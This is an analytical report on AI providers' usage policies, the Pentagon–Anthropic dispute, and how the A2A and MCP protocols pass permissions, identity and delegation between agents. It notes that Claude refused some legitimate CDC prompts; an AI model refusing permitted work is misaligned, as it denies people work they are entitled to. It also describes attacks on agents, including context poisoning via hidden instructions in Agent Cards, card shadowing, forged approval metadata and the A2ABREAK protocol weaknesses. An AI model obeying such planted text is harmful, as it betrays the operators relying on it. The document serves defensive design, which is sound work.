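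Rational members of the group can correct for the unilateralist's curse by assuming, before they act, that everyone else has declined. In one version of the model, where the action's true value and the agents' errors in estimating it both follow a standard normal distribution, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* warns against assuming that the curse affects every kind of agent.

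Providers would find this correction hard to apply. A provider should be more cautious than its own judgment suggests if it is one of several candidates for a task, but less cautious if it is in a chain of providers that can each veto the task. The same request may reach it in either situation, and it usually can't tell which.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that members of a group defer to existing laws or to a majority vote. A vote among the three providers above would refuse tasks 2 and 3, since two of the three refuse each of them. This result falls between the union, which contains all three tasks, and the intersection, which is empty. Providers hold no such votes, so the law is the more realistic common rule, though Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws recreate the problem between countries. They also raise an objection to deferring. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues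 would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the Vietnam War that he gave to the press, so a group that always follows its majority would prevent useful dissent as well as reckless dissent.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon (now calling itself the Department of War) was dealing with AI providers whose usage policies differed. It had no objection to Claude's abilities. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

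Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for the Department. The military version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic could not enforce these bans technically or directly see what the Department did with its model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and to let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but asked to keep the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated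 what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move off Claude if it preferred another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

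The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. This is weak evidence of what those vendors signed, because a vendor that raised no objection may have accepted the clause as it stood or negotiated limits of its own. Among the published policies, OpenAI's national security principles come close to Anthropic's two bans, while Google and SpaceXSI have no general rule on military use, though both restrict some invasions of privacy. Judging by these policies, a buyer could more easily have found another provider for autonomous weapons than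 for surveillance. But Anthropic's own military policy shows that a provider's public terms don't reliably indicate what it offers a government.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had denied it a fair process and had no reasonable basis for the designation. She set that designation aside. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

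The second designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the law as covering any supplier able to manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using old versions for ever. They also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, saying the Department had excluded the company for refusing a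 contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, had made a similar argument against the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions on its product.

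On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force.

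### Why the Pentagon did not simply switch

With a free choice of providers, the Department could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from another provider that accepted its terms, as Judge Lin noted it was entitled to do. Instead it spent months trying to change Anthropic's terms and then threatened the company.

Capability seems to be part of the explanation. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the law he threatened to use applies to companies essential to national security. Even after the designation, the Department kept negotiating and described the two sides as "very close". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. The Department would have had little reason to keep talking if other models had been good enough for everything it wanted.

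Switching was also slow. The Department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it banned other contractors from using it, and Anthropic stressed this contradiction in court.

The Department could choose among providers for a new purchase, but contractors had already built Claude into products that they sold to the Department, and a refusal there might stop the whole system. In one case, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the use of its technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that a question like this raised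 doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Excluding Anthropic removed that possible veto from every such chain. The appeals court accepted that the Department could exclude the company entirely instead of examining each contractor's uses of Claude. In the model, the exclusion shrinks the union of refusals but does not change the intersection for any task that another provider would accept.

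The "any lawful use" clause removes refusals across every model the Department buys, which changing suppliers alone cannot do. Most platform rules would add refusals instead. If every supplier signs the clause without exceptions, their contracts forbid only what the law forbids, so the Department's choice of supplier no longer affects which uses are permitted. The models' trained behaviour could still differ. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

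A large enough customer can therefore change what providers refuse, which the simple model assumes is fixed. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it. Anthropic kept its two bans at a cost it puts in the billions of dollars, although according to Hegseth other suppliers were ready to replace it. A provider that cared only about the immediate effect of its refusal would probably have given way.

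Few operators could put a provider under that kind of pressure, and few would need to. An insurer that dislikes provider A's review rule can move the drafting of refusal letters to provider B without changing the rest of its system. In some tools, such as the one Glama lists, an operator can change the agent with a single configuration setting.

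## What do A2A and MCP carry between providers, and what do they leave out?

Suppose the insurer moves its refusal letters to provider B by sending whole claims to company B's agent over A2A. The two sides then exchange four kinds of object, with fields defined in version 1.0 of the A2A specification. The table lists what each object contains in this example and what it has no field for.

| Object | What it contains | What it has no field for |
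|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | Company B's name, the agent's description and skills, how to log in | The model, its provider, the usage policy |
| Message | The claim file, the instructions, the sender's role | The skill wanted, the limits on the task |
| Task | An identifier, a status, past messages, the outputs | A coded reason for refusing, the tools and other agents used |
| Artifact | The letter, with a name and description | The model that wrote it, whether a person reviewed it |

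Either company can still write the missing information somewhere, usually as free text. The other company's software then has to find it and determine whether to trust it.

### The Agent Card

Company B publishes its card at a standard address on its website. The card must give the addresses that accept requests and the agent's name, description, version, skills, input and output formats, and optional capabilities, such as streaming results.

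The optional `provider` field is easy to misread because it gives the name and web address of company B, which offers the agent, and not those of provider B, whose model will read the customer's file. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the same data model, lists no card field for a model name or a usage policy either.

The gap follows from A2A's principle of opaque execution, which lets company B keep its methods private and change them without breaking its customers' software. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this attractive for work between companies, but point out that it makes faults harder to trace, results harder to verify and liability harder to assign.

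For example, company B could replace provider B with a cheaper provider without changing the card, and the claims agent would keep sending files.

Opaque execution still allows company B to disclose its provider. Company B could name the model in the card's description or in the extended card, a fuller version that an agent can offer to logged-in customers. Naming the model and its usage policy would reveal little about how company B's agent plans its work, so the case for keeping them secret seems weaker than it is for prompts or plans. But another company's program can't reliably find these details if they could be anywhere in a paragraph of prose.

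### What a signature on the card proves

Company B may sign its card, though A2A does not require it to. The same JSON content can be written with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, so company B first converts the card to a standard form. It sorts the fields, strips unnecessary spaces, and drops some default values and any existing signatures. It then signs the result with its private key. The claims agent repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changed the card's content after company B signed it.

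The check can catch what Ghumare calls shadowing, in which a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where files should be sent. But an attacker can also sign the fake card with their own key and include a link to that key in the signature. The claims agent therefore has to know already which key belongs to company B, or at least confirm that the key comes from company B's domain.

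Ghumare also warns of context poisoning, in which the descriptions and examples on a card contain hidden instructions for the model that reads them. A valid signature does not protect against this if whoever controls the key wrote the instructions.

Company B could claim in its card that a person reviews every refusal, and sign the card. The signature would prove that company B made the claim, but not that anyone reviews the refusals. The signature is also not attestation, which is evidence of the software or model actually running, because it covers only the text of the card.

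### The message to company B

The claims agent next sends a message in several parts, which might be the customer's letter, the photographs, the repair bills and the insurer's instructions. The message also has a role, which shows only whether the client or the agent doing the work sent it. The role is the same whether a claims handler typed the message or the claims agent's model wrote it.

This message can carry Provider A's review rule only as text. An instruction to get a claims handler's approval before refusing a claim might appear next to a request to keep the letter polite, and the format does not distinguish a binding condition from a preference.

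The insurer's developers could invent a field, such as `reviewRequired`, but company B's software would probably ignore it. The specification recommends that programs ignore fields they do not recognise, so that older software keeps working when the protocol is extended. The `metadata` map is a safer place, because a sender may put any named values there. Company B's software would accept the entry, but would be unlikely to act on it unless the two companies had agreed what it meant.

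The message also has no field for the skill the sender wants. Company B's card might list three skills: extracting figures, assessing cover and writing to customers. If the insurer wants only the first two, it has to say so in prose, and company B's agent has to infer which skills it means. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a card can declare which permissions each skill needs, but requests don't specify the skill. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, so it has an interest in such gaps, but anyone can confirm this one from the list of fields.

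An MCP request, by contrast, names the tool it calls. Since July 2026, requests sent over HTTP must also include that name in a header, so that a gateway can read it without opening the rest of the request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers reject requests in which the header and the body don't match. If company B's agent sends letters through a tool called `send_letter`, company B can write a rule that blocks any request with that name or holds it for approval. The insurer can't write such a rule for its A2A message, because company B's agent has to infer from the text that it should send a letter.

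AGNTCY proposes an addition to A2A that would let the caller declare the skill, actions and resources it expects the task to involve. Company B's agent could then refuse excess work when the message arrived, rather than several tool calls later. Nobody has registered this addition yet.

### The task and the letter

If company B's agent opens a task for the claim, the task's status can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or can show that the agent is waiting for input or authorisation.

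"Rejected" means that the agent has decided not to do the task. Company B's agent can use it to report that provider B's model refused, but only if company B's software recognises the refusal. If the model writes that it cannot help and the software treats this as an ordinary answer, the task will end as "completed", with the refusal in the artifact instead of the letter.

A2A has no set of codes for why an agent rejected a task, though the agent can explain why in a text message attached to the status. The claims agent would have to read that text to tell a breach of provider B's usage policy from a simple mismatch, such as company B not handling water damage. It should probably try another agent after a mismatch, but have a person review a policy refusal before anyone tries a different provider.

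If the agent accepts the task, it returns the letter as an artifact. No field records which model wrote it or whether anyone reviewed it. Company B's agent might mention in a status message that nobody has checked the letter, but a client that loses its connection can miss such messages, and the specification warns against using messages for critical information. The agent could instead put the warning in the artifact, so that it at least arrives with the letter.

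The task can also contain a history of the messages between the claims agent and company B's agent, but that history need not mention the photograph tool. The insurer may therefore be unable to tell from the task whether the photographs went to provider C or stayed within company B.

### Asking for permission along the chain

A2A has a mechanism that suits the review rule quite well. An agent that needs permission partway through a task can set the task's status to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs, such as a password for another service or a person's approval of a step that is hard to undo.

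In the insurance example, company B's agent would write the refusal, stop before sending it and change the task's status. If the claims agent is itself doing an A2A task for the insurer's claims system, it can put its own task into the same state, and the claims system can show the request to a claims handler. The request then crosses two hops in a standard form, even though the agents run on different providers' models.

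The handler's answer is less standard. A2A version 1.0 does not specify whether a "yes" covers this exact letter, the letter after company B's agent has reworded it, or every refusal on the file. It also does not specify whether or when the "yes" expires, or whether the handler can withdraw it. AGNTCY quotes a clause from the working draft of the specification, under which A2A does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the answer. The agent's own software, the issuer of the permission or an addition to the protocol has to define them.

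Under the draft, an agent may not treat the change of status as permission in itself. It also may not assume that permission obtained this way covers later messages on the same task, unless whoever defined the permission allows that. If the handler approves a letter and the claims agent then asks for a correction, company B's agent should not assume that it may send the corrected version.

By default, the permission goes to company B's agent over a separate secure channel, because every agent that passed it back through the chain could otherwise read it. Companies that do send it through the chain should encrypt it and tie it to the agent that asked for it. With a separate channel, the claims agent may not notice that work has resumed unless it checks the task regularly or has signed up for updates. Company B's agent may send the letter as soon as it has the approval, before the claims agent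 hears anything.

AGNTCY outlines a more complete solution, a signed object that names the person who gave approval, the agents in between, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. A server could check all of these before acting. AGNTCY does not issue these objects yet, and it acknowledges that they would omit the task's purpose, which remains free text that no server can check an action against. Rules that depend on purpose, such as OpenAI's ban on campaign work, would therefore still be difficult to enforce.

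None of this helps if the insurer's message omits the review rule, because company B's agent then has no reason to ask.

### Where a usage policy could go

Anyone can add to A2A through extensions. Each extension has a web address as its name and a document that explains its meaning. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card. A client asks for them in a header and puts the data in the `metadata` map under the extension's name. This solves the problem with `reviewRequired`, because both companies can look up what an entry means.

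A2A's guide *Extensions* suggests that an agent could use an extension to publish structured data about its compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Company B could publish its provider, its model and the version of the usage policy in the same way. An extension can also restrict the form of messages. In the guide's example, a healthcare extension requires senders to encrypt patient data and put it in a standard medical format. An insurance extension could similarly require senders to specify who must review any task that might end in a refusal.

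Several working extensions come close to what the insurer needs. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Identity Machines that can check the purpose, budget, capability, model and use of personal data before an agent accepts a task. Checking the purpose could help company B obey provider B's rules, because an agent that receives a list of addresses to sort, for example, would also receive the reason for sorting them.

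APOA, a smaller project, puts a signed permission into the message. The receiving server checks the signature and expiry date, whether anyone has revoked the permission, and whether its scope, constraints and rules allow the skill. This is much closer to a limit that travels with a task, but it works only with agents that have installed the APOA extension.

Stephens and colleagues also describe an extension that records each tool or agent that an agent calls. If a called agent also supports the extension, its record can be included in the caller's, so that the combined record shows the whole chain. In the insurance example, the insurer could see that company B's agent called the photograph tool. It might still not see provider C, because the tool's operator calls C and doesn't have to keep such a record.

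Twilio, a communications company, built an extension that reports how quickly an agent responds, so that its voice software can choose a suitable one. The standard card had no field for response time, just as it had none for usage policies. Apparently a field gets added when a customer wants it enough, and so far response time has had more obvious commercial value than usage policies.

Extensions give the receiving agent more control than they give the caller. Company B can mark an extension as required on its card, and must then return an error to clients that do not support it. The insurer cannot require an extension in the same way. If it asks for one that company B's agent does not support, the agent may ignore the request and carry on with the task. The response should list the extensions that the agent switched on, but by then the insurer has already sent the customer's file. The insurer's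 software therefore has to check the card first and withhold the file if the extension is missing.

An extension also can't add fields to A2A's core objects or new values to its fixed lists, so it couldn't create a status called "refused under usage policy". An agent refusing on those grounds would have to use "rejected" and put the reason in the metadata, where only software that supports the extension would look for it.

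Adoption of a usage-policy extension is likely to be slow. Agentic Portal's *Extensions in A2A*, which reproduces a later version of the project's guide, lists example extensions for personalisation, timestamps, tracing and routing, but none for usage policies. An official extension needs a working implementation and a majority vote of the project's technical committee. The standard developer kits must still leave an approved extension off by default, and software can conform to A2A without supporting it.

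### Why an agent should distrust extension data

The project's guide advises developers to treat all extension data from an outside party as untrusted input. A caller can write anything in the metadata. A political consultant could give "market research" as the purpose of sorting voters' addresses, and the task would pass a check of its stated purpose.

False permissions are even more dangerous. The metadata might include a false entry for a claims handler's approval of the refusal. If company B's agent accepts it without checking, anyone who can send the agent a message can get a refusal letter sent. The guide therefore forbids extensions that bypass an agent's main security controls.

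AGNTCY suggests that, in its proposed extension, a caller's declarations may narrow what the caller was already allowed to do but never widen it. Company B's agent could then obey an instruction to wait for review without checking who wrote it, because the worst likely result is a delay. It would need proof before accepting an entry marking the review as complete. The rule is also safe when the receiving agent lacks the extension, because that agent applies its usual permissions.

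A false limit can still do harm under this rule. Someone who wanted a claim to fail could forbid Company B's agent to open the plumber's report. The agent would be following a genuine restriction on its access and would reach the wrong decision. For most conditions in usage policies, though, wrongly obeying a limit does much less harm than wrongly accepting a permission.

### Who chooses the model behind an MCP tool

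After receiving the claim, company B's agent calls the photograph tool over MCP. Its request contains the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version, the name and version of the calling application, and a list of the features that application supports. Each request includes the last three because the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake in which the two sides used to exchange them. These details identify company B's software, but not the insurer or the usage policy under which the work began.

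The tool then needs a model to judge the photographs. Under MCP's older sampling feature, the tool's server could send a prompt and the photographs back to company B's application. That application chose a model, could ask a person to approve the request, ran the model and returned its answer. The server could suggest a model, but the application could substitute a comparable one from another provider, such as Gemini for Claude.

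If company B used provider B for everything, provider B's model would also assess the photographs, and provider C would never receive them. Xiong and colleagues consider this arrangement especially important because it leaves authority with the application that calls the tool.

*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gives the maintainers' reasons for deprecating sampling in the July revision. Few applications had supported it, although it had been in the standard since November 2024. It was also hard to build properly, because an application needed a way for people to approve requests, logic for choosing a model, security measures and, after a later change, support for repeated tool calls.

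Security was another reason, because a malicious server could use sampling to slip instructions into the client's model or extract data through it. Van Gent adds that calling a provider directly gives servers "full control over model selection". Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* tells developers to make these calls with their own API keys.

When the tool's operator uses its own key, it accepts provider C's usage policy and pays provider C's bill. This means the operator, rather than company B, chooses the policy, even though it knows the least of any party about the original task.

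In practice, the change may be smaller than it sounds. Few applications supported sampling, so many servers that needed a model must already have been calling one directly. Sampling also never guaranteed that the work would stay under the customer's chosen policy, because the tool's server had the photographs and could have sent them to provider C without telling anyone. It did give an honest operator a standard way to keep the work under that policy, but new tools now have little reason to use it.

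Under the register of deprecated features from Model Context Protocol (2026), sampling can be removed in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, but the way it works has already changed. A server can no longer send the client a separate request in the middle of a call. Instead, it returns an "input required" result that contains its request, and the client repeats the original call with the answer included, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). The old sampling method has no channel on connections that use the new revision, according to Model Context Protocol's Python documentation.

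An operator that wants to be open about its provider can name that provider in the tool's description. It can also use an "input required" result to ask the user, for example, whether the tool may send these photographs to provider C. Company B's agent could pass that question up to the insurer by pausing its own A2A task. This would let the insurer object before the photographs were sent, but it would interrupt a person for what may be a routine step.

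The July revision also standardised the labels that link records of the same job across systems. A trace can begin in company B's application, follow the tool call to the server and then continue to whatever the server calls next, including a model provider. But company B would see the call to provider C only if the tool's operator shared its records, and outside suppliers may well prefer not to share them.

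### Limits that neither protocol passes on

Two analyses from 2026 reach similar conclusions about MCP and A2A. Xiong and colleagues describe MCP as necessary for connecting systems but not sufficient for governing them. An MCP tool description covers what a tool does and how to call it, but it cannot establish that a particular call is authorised or fits an organisation's policy, so the calling application has to check. For A2A, they conclude that serious use will need better audit records than the protocol guarantees, and they list checking Agent Cards at scale as an unsolved problem. They reviewed documents and did not test running systems, but the protocols' published fields support their reading.

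AGNTCY finds that neither A2A nor MCP fully specifies what happens when an agent needs authority it does not have. A2A has standardised how the agent pauses and requests permission. According to AGNTCY, the limits that should narrow with each delegation are unfinished, as are permissions that cover one task and expire when it ends. MCP's official extension for long-running tasks has a similar pause under a different name, so an approval that crosses both protocols would need to be translated.

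Neither protocol's core includes attestation or a field for limits inherited from an earlier agent. Leaving them out has some advantages. A2A treats agents as ordinary business software and relies on existing web security to identify callers, which made it easier for companies to adopt. Usage policies also change often, and their differences would be hard to reduce to a shared list of codes. A yes-or-no field would misstate Anthropic's review rule, which has various exemptions, and a field detailed enough to be accurate would need frequent revision.

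A smaller addition would avoid most of that difficulty. The card could name the model's provider and link to its current usage policy, and the message could include a field for conditions that the receiving agent must accept or reject before it starts. These additions wouldn't prove that company B follows the policy or the conditions, but the claims agent could see that provider B has no review rule and ask for one.

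According to AGNTCY, automatic checks on what an agent may do are currently practical mainly when the agent calls a named MCP tool. In the insurance example, company B and the tool's operator run those checks. The insurer knows the review rule but can explain it only in the A2A message.

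## Can the receiving agent check who started the task and what was allowed?

The insurer's instructions reach company B's agent as text, and the agent has to decide how far to rely on them. Suppose the insurer's claims system (A0) gave the task to the claims agent (A1), which passed it to company B's agent (A2). A2 can confirm that the request comes from A1 by checking a password or key. This ordinary authentication doesn't show who gave A1 the task, or whether A1 is asking for more than A0 allowed.

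Proof from A0 would not be enough by itself, because a thief could copy it and attach it to a different request. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) therefore has A2 check the caller's identity and the authority behind the task separately. A2A has a standard way to check the caller's identity but not the authority.

### How A2A loses track of the first caller

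Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, searched the A2A specification for weaknesses that any software following it would have. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 short statements, 283 of which describe how an exchange moves from one state to another, such as a task going from "working" to "completed". After removing duplicates, they had a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions.

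Language models then looked for paths through this model that break one of the specification's own security goals. The team manually reviewed 16 candidates, confirming 11, rejecting four and setting aside one duplicate. The correct findings seem to have depended on building the model first. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it suggested nine weaknesses over two runs, and all nine were wrong.

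The 11 weaknesses remain even under "full compliance", where every party follows every requirement and recommendation and turns on every optional safeguard, including signatures on Agent Cards. To remove them, Company B would have to add protections that the specification doesn't define. The study covers only the text of version 1.0, so it doesn't show whether anyone has exploited the weaknesses, and some companies may already have protections of their own.

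One of the 11 is the loss of the originator's identity. A2A establishes identity in the connection between two agents and leaves it out of the message. Each hop is a new connection, so each agent knows only its immediate caller. The protocol has no field for the originator, no identifier for the chain and no signed record of the agents in between.

The gap matters most when an agent pauses to ask for permission. Suppose company B's agent has passed part of the claim to a third company's agent, which needs access to the customer's bank records. Its request travels back through company B's agent and the claims agent to a claims handler, who sees only a request from the claims agent. The protocol doesn't show the handler which agent needs the access or how many companies are in between. The bank gets no better information, so neither the handler nor the bank can make an informed decision.

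Lotfi and colleagues propose that agents include a signed token listing the originator and the delegation chain whenever they ask for permission, and that the credentials they receive work only for the intended recipient. In a formal model of the A2A protocol, the checking software found a case that broke the identity rule without the token, but the rule held with it. The team reported this weakness to A2A's maintainers, along with a second weakness, that the protocol assigns owners to tasks but not to conversation contexts. The maintainers are working with the team on changes.

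### Why OAuth works best within one trust domain

Companies already widely use a system called OAuth to give software limited access. An authorization server checks who the user is and which application is requesting access, then issues an access token, a piece of data that the application presents to a database or service in order to use it. Inside the insurer, a claims handler signs in once, the insurer's authorization server issues a token to the claims agent, and the claims database accepts the token because the database relies on the same server. Systems that rely on the same authority form a trust domain.

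*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, concludes that OAuth handles agents well within a single trust domain but is less suitable when they cross domains, delegate to other agents or keep working long after the user has left. Company B has its own authorization server and no reason to accept a token from the insurer's server unless the two companies have arranged it.

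Checking is difficult partly because OAuth let developers choose their own token format for nine years, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) recounts. Many tokens were strings that only the issuing server could interpret, and a standard readable format arrived only in 2021. Companies worked around this with token exchange, in which one domain's server accepts another domain's token and issues one of its own. This gives company B full control over whom it trusts, but it also has to run the exchange service and maintain a policy for each partner.

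Token exchange therefore suits pairs of companies that know each other. If 20 companies all delegated work to one another, they would need up to 190 pairwise arrangements. Universities avoid this problem with federations such as eduGAIN, whose members accept each other's sign-ins under common rules. There is not yet an equivalent for agents from different companies that most businesses have joined.

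Within one domain, token exchange can also preserve the originator's identity. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a system in which the token has one field for the user and another for the agent acting for that user. Each further agent adds a layer inside the agent field, so the last server in the chain can read the whole sequence of agents. A single sign-on service issues all these tokens, which is realistic inside the insurer but not across the insurer, company B and the tool's operator.

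MCP also uses OAuth, and its July 2026 revision clarified the boundaries between trust domains. When an authorization response identifies the server that issued it, the client must now check that identity. Credentials also stay tied to the server that issued them, so a client can't reuse one company's credential with another company's server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes these as established OAuth practices that MCP now spells out. These rules cover the connection between company B's application and the photograph tool, but not the tool's call to provider C, because, as South points out, MCP treats a server's access to other services as a separate matter.

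### What new identity documents add

In an open market, company B's agent will sometimes call a tool whose operator has never heard of company B. MCP originally dealt with this by letting any application register itself automatically. South criticises this because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable company.

The replacement uses a web address as the application's identity. MCP adopted it in November 2025, according to GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*. Company B publishes a short JSON document at an address it controls, with its application's name and public keys. The tool's authorization server fetches the document and can then check that the caller holds the matching private key. The latest draft of the underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), forbids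 secrets of any kind in the JSON document. The draft also warns that company B must keep control of the address indefinitely, because anyone who takes over an expired domain can take over the identity.

This identifies the calling software, but not the claims handler it is working for or any agent earlier in the chain. It also doesn't distinguish between two agents that use the same application.

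A signed badge gives more detail about the agent itself. In AGNTCY's *Verifiable Credentials*, an Agent Badge links an agent's identifier to the organisation that issued the badge and to one definition of the agent, such as its A2A Agent Card. Each software version gets its own badge, so the insurer could tell that company B had released a new version since the last claim. But a badge that contains an Agent Card has the same gaps as the card, so company B could probably replace provider B without a new badge.

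Lotfi and colleagues propose also letting an outside body sign a statement that an agent has a skill it advertises. As with signed cards, the client would have to know beforehand which public key to trust.

Several groups are trying to turn ideas like these into standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can use OAuth and existing identity standards without a new protocol. Its writers include employees of OpenAI, Amazon and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted their draft and replaced it with one of its own. Adoption probably gives the proposal a better chance than most of becoming a standard, although its reliance on existing tools may leave some cross-company problems unsolved.

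According to *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and only a few hops, and they don't adequately express or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a verifiable list of delegations to OAuth tokens. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) uses certificates instead. In this design, each organisation approves its agents in a registry, and an agent from another organisation can start one of them only with an explicit signed grant.

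For now, the number of proposals is an obstacle, because the insurer and company B could each choose a sound scheme and still be unable to read each other's tokens. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) refers to several dozen individual drafts on parts of the problem and notes that no standard yet defines a portable record of who used whose credential through which chain of delegation. The IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its official remit only in June 2026.

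### How permissions shrink along a chain

Knowing that a claims handler started the task still leaves open what the handler allowed. Let Scope(i) be the set of actions that agent i in the chain may take. Attenuation is the rule that

Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i)

for every hop, so a delegated permission may stay the same or shrink but never grow. If every hop follows the rule, no agent in the chain can have a permission that the originator did not grant.

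This rule applies to limits on money and time if each limit is treated as a set of allowed actions. Suppose the insurer's claims system lets the claims agent pay the customer up to €2,000 by Friday. The claims agent can then let company B's agent pay the same customer up to €500 by Wednesday, because the original permission already covers every such payment. It can't let company B's agent pay a plumber €50, because the original permission only covers payments to the customer.

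In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero recommend giving a subagent only the permissions its part of the task needs. An attacker who takes over an agent at the end of a chain can then do little damage. Most proposals for delegating between agents share this principle, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that the agreement rests on a few early papers and is not a settled consensus.

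*Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that a record of who delegated to whom does not by itself enforce attenuation, the rule that permissions can only narrow as a task is passed on. For example, Trujillo reads the OAuth token exchange standard as requiring every later token to be a subset of the earlier grant. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that the mechanism doesn't enforce this, so a client can receive a permission that an agent earlier in the chain never had. Whether permissions stay within the earlier grant therefore depends on how carefully each company has set up its authorization server.

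Attenuation also has limits even when every server enforces it. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email. Each permission may be harmless alone, but together they let the agent send confidential documents to an outsider, and an ordinary token doesn't forbid the combination. Company B's agent poses the same risk if it is allowed to read the customer's bank details and write to repair firms.

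Splitting a budget causes a similar problem. If company B's agent may spend €2,000, it can give two subagents €2,000 each without breaking the rule at either hop, and together they could spend €4,000. Some system has to keep a running total, and a token can't do that because it doesn't change when another agent spends money.

### A token chain, block by block

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol for use with MCP, A2A and ordinary web connections. The protocol enforces attenuation through a token that grows as agents pass it on. In the paper's example, a user asks an orchestrating agent to research a topic, that agent gives the search to a specialist, and the token ends up with three blocks.

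| Block | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The user's system | Permission to use search and email, a $5 budget, at most three delegations, expiry after 30 minutes |
| Delegation | The orchestrating agent | The specialist's identity, permission to use search only, a $1 budget, the reason for the delegation |
| Completion | The specialist | A fingerprint of the result, a cost of $0.03, the amount of text processed |

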